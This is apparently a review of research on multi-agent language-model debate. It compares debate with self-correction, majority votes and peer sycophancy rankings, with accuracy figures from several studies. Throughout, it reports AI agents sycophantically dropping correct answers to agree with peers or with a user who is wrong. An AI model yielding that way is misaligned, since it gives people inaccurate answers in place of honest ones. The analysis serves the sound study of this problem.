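Yao and colleagues tried to connect these changes with sycophancy. In debates on common-sense questions, they found a correlation of 0.90 between how often an agent abandoned a correct position and a sycophancy score from 0 to 100, which GPT-5 mini assigned after reading the dialogue. They conclude that agents lose correct answers through superficial agreement, but the two measures overlap. They instructed GPT-5 mini to look for agents that changed their response to match others without independent reasoning, and an agent that drops a correct answer for a peer's wrong one will usually appear to fit that description.

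They also varied the agents' manner with eight prompts, from a "troublemaker" told to put accuracy before agreement to a "peacemaker" told to please the other agents even at the expense of facts. Pairs of peacemakers generally did badly. The researchers recommend mixing the two roles because mixed groups were often the most accurate, but the advantage was small. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.6 per cent with no such prompt, and between 82.0 and 83.9 per cent across the combinations tested. Qwen3-32B paired with Llama 3.3-70B did best with two troublemakers, at 82.1 per cent compared with 81.0. The best of 45 or 81 combinations will also look somewhat better than it is, because its top score is probably due in part to chance.

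A judge agent with the power to decide made two-agent debates more accurate, and where the judge fell on the scale from troublemaker to peacemaker made little difference. Sycophancy scores rose over the rounds, so the researchers suggest stopping debates after two or three rounds.

Whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. Three copies of Qwen3-32B scored 72.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while one copy scored 66.5 per cent. But three agents can outvote one agent's mistake without discussion. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) more fairly compared a group's majority vote before and after debate.

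Their groups combined GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in ten ways. After two rounds of debate, accuracy was lower in all ten groups on common-sense questions and in seven of ten on MMLU, but higher in six of ten on school mathematics. The largest loss was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent. Several of the other changes were smaller than two points, within the uncertainty of the estimates.

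Agents gave up correct answers most often when no peer agreed with them. The researchers tried to counter this with a prompt saying that the agent would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but agents gave up correct answers no less often, and in many cases more often. The prompt might have helped if agents had been trading accuracy for harmony. The result fits better with agents mistaking their peers' answers for good evidence, though a payoff that exists only in the prompt is a weak incentive.

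### Debate compared with thinking again alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared three conditions to separate the effect of peers from changes that agents would make alone. In each condition, teams of ten identical agents had three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent saw its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. The third condition replaced the peers' messages with reasoning about unrelated problems. In all three conditions, the most common final answer became the team's answer.

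| Task and model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard MMLU subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Hard MMLU subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard MMLU subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

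Debate never beat self-correction in this table, although the differences for Llama are too small to rule out chance. With Qwen, debate scored six points lower than self-correction on MMLU, but this gap disappeared when the researchers made the models' output more random, mostly because self-correction got worse.

The paper attributes much of the damage to sycophantic conformity, but several of its own figures suggest another cause. Ministral's collapse on arithmetic is the largest effect in the table, and in that test its agents adopted the most common peer answer only 26.5 per cent of the time. Agreement within the team was also lower after debate (42 per cent) than after self-correction (55 per cent), so the agents were not converging on a shared mistake. The additional text seems to have disrupted their calculations and scattered their answers.

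Qwen lost 6.9 per cent of its correct arithmetic answers in debate and 6.2 per cent when revising alone, so peer influence can account for very little of the loss in debate. The final answers of a larger version, Qwen2.5-32B, matched the most common peer answer 95.4 per cent of the time, the highest rate in the study, yet it lost none of its correct answers in debate.

Another of their measures is the oracle gap, the difference between how often at least one agent is right and how often the team is. They present it as correct knowledge that teams discard because of sycophancy. On the MMLU subjects, however, the gap was larger in all three models when agents worked without peers. For Llama, it was 41.7 points after self-correction and 24.3 after debate. When ten agents work separately, their answers vary more, so one of them is more likely to be right by luck.

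The evidence on computation is clearer. Debates used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) as self-correction, mostly because every agent had to read its peers' reasoning. A single Qwen agent that was given a longer output limit and asked to check its work scored 66.7 per cent on the MMLU subjects using 619 tokens, while the ten-agent debate scored 60.7 per cent using 17,401.

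Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) argue in *CONSENSAGENT* that sycophantic agents need more rounds to reach consensus because they reinforce each other's responses instead of examining them. Their system counters this by rewriting the agents' prompts during the discussion, and they report that it was more accurate than single agents and other multi-agent methods on six reasoning datasets. Yao and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which deference ends a debate too soon. Both could happen, since agents may keep swapping answers if they echo different peers but agree at once if they echo the same one.

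### Collapses and corrections

A small change in accuracy can hide many changes of answer. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, record what happened to each group's majority. Three copies of GLM-4.6, for instance, debated 200 questions:

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

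Accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent, but the debate overturned six correct majorities (collapses) and five wrong ones (corrections). How often agents switch answers does not show the balance between collapses and corrections either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, yet Llama groups lost 8.5 per cent of their correct majorities and Claude groups lost 2.2 per cent.

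In 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, Li and colleagues found 253 collapses, 59 per cent of which began in the first round of discussion. In the 6,525 debates among models that the researchers ran themselves, keeping the first vote and ignoring the debate would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. The Resistance–Receptivity trade-off therefore applies to whole groups too.

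A more selective rule kept the first vote only when the majority changed in the first round. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this rule prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections. All 74 prevented collapses were in four sets of runs where collapses were common. In the other runs, the rule's only effect was to lose seven corrections.

Li and colleagues also compared debate with private revision, in which each agent received the debate prompt with only its own earlier response. Both began from the same first answers. Across 12 combinations of model and task, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, which seems to contradict Bertalanič and Fortuna.

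Ties explain much of the contrast. Votes among agents working alone tie more often, and Li and colleagues counted every tie as wrong. When they instead gave each tie the credit that a random choice among the tied answers would earn on average, private revision scored between 1.6 points worse than debate and 0.4 points better. Much of debate's benefit in their groups therefore came from avoiding ties. Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten agents per team instead of three and used the agents' stated confidence to settle ties, so a tie was not automatically counted as wrong.

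Groups lost correct majorities and corrected wrong ones less often when the model reasoned more. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from low to medium reduced the share of correct majorities lost from 3.1 to 2.2 per cent and the share of wrong majorities corrected from 16.0 to 12.2 per cent.

None of these debates can show how many collapses began with an agent that still privately favoured the right answer. Asking each agent privately after every round would show whether the correct agents had come to favour another answer or had only stopped stating theirs. A secret ballot could correct the group's decision only in the second case.

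### Warning agents about sycophantic peers

A group could also give less weight to agreement it has reason to distrust. Kasprova and colleagues tested this with agents discussing a user's claim, which was always wrong. They gave the agents a ranking of their peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

They calculated the rankings from one of three scores, using separate practice questions:

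- The base score measures how readily a model sides with the user when no peers are present.
- The discussion-based score uses the model's final answers in practice discussions.
- The dynamic score starts from the base score and adds 0.2 each time the model switches to the user's side during a discussion, so its labels can change between rounds.

The researchers measured siding with the user in several ways, none of which requires knowing the correct answer. One measure is the share of questions on which a model endorsed the user's answer after choosing a different one in a neutral test. A peer that scores high on this measure may agree with the user even when it would otherwise give a different answer.

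The base score worked best, raising the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points compared with discussions without a ranking, and by 14 points on 15 new subjects. The smallest Llama model improved most, by 22 points. Without rankings, accuracy fell during discussion, and the small Llama models had considerable influence. With rankings, accuracy rose and agents more often moved towards the Qwen models' answers. Kasprova and colleagues also report that the group's sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8 per cent.

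The prompt that introduces the ranking may also lead agents to suspect that the present user is wrong. It mentions users' "incorrect stance" and describes less sycophantic agents as "more reliable in past cases" at resisting it. The user was always wrong, so anything that made agents readier to answer "incorrect" would have raised accuracy, even if they ignored which peer had which label.

Two controls address part of this concern. When the labels were random, agents still tended to side with the user less than they did without a ranking, so the wording probably has some effect by itself. But the real rankings generally reduced sycophancy more and affected accuracy more consistently, which suggests that agents did use the labels. Labels based on each model's accuracy, but still worded as levels of sycophancy, also gave mixed results.

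An agent that used the ranking well would give little weight to a sycophantic peer's agreement with the user, since the peer might have agreed even if the user were wrong, but extra weight to its disagreement. An agent that simply trusts low-ranked peers less would wrongly discount that disagreement.

Kasprova and colleagues could separate these explanations by making the user right on half of the questions. If the ranking helps agents weigh their peers' answers, accuracy should not drop when the user is right. If it mostly makes them trust the user less, they should start rejecting correct claims.
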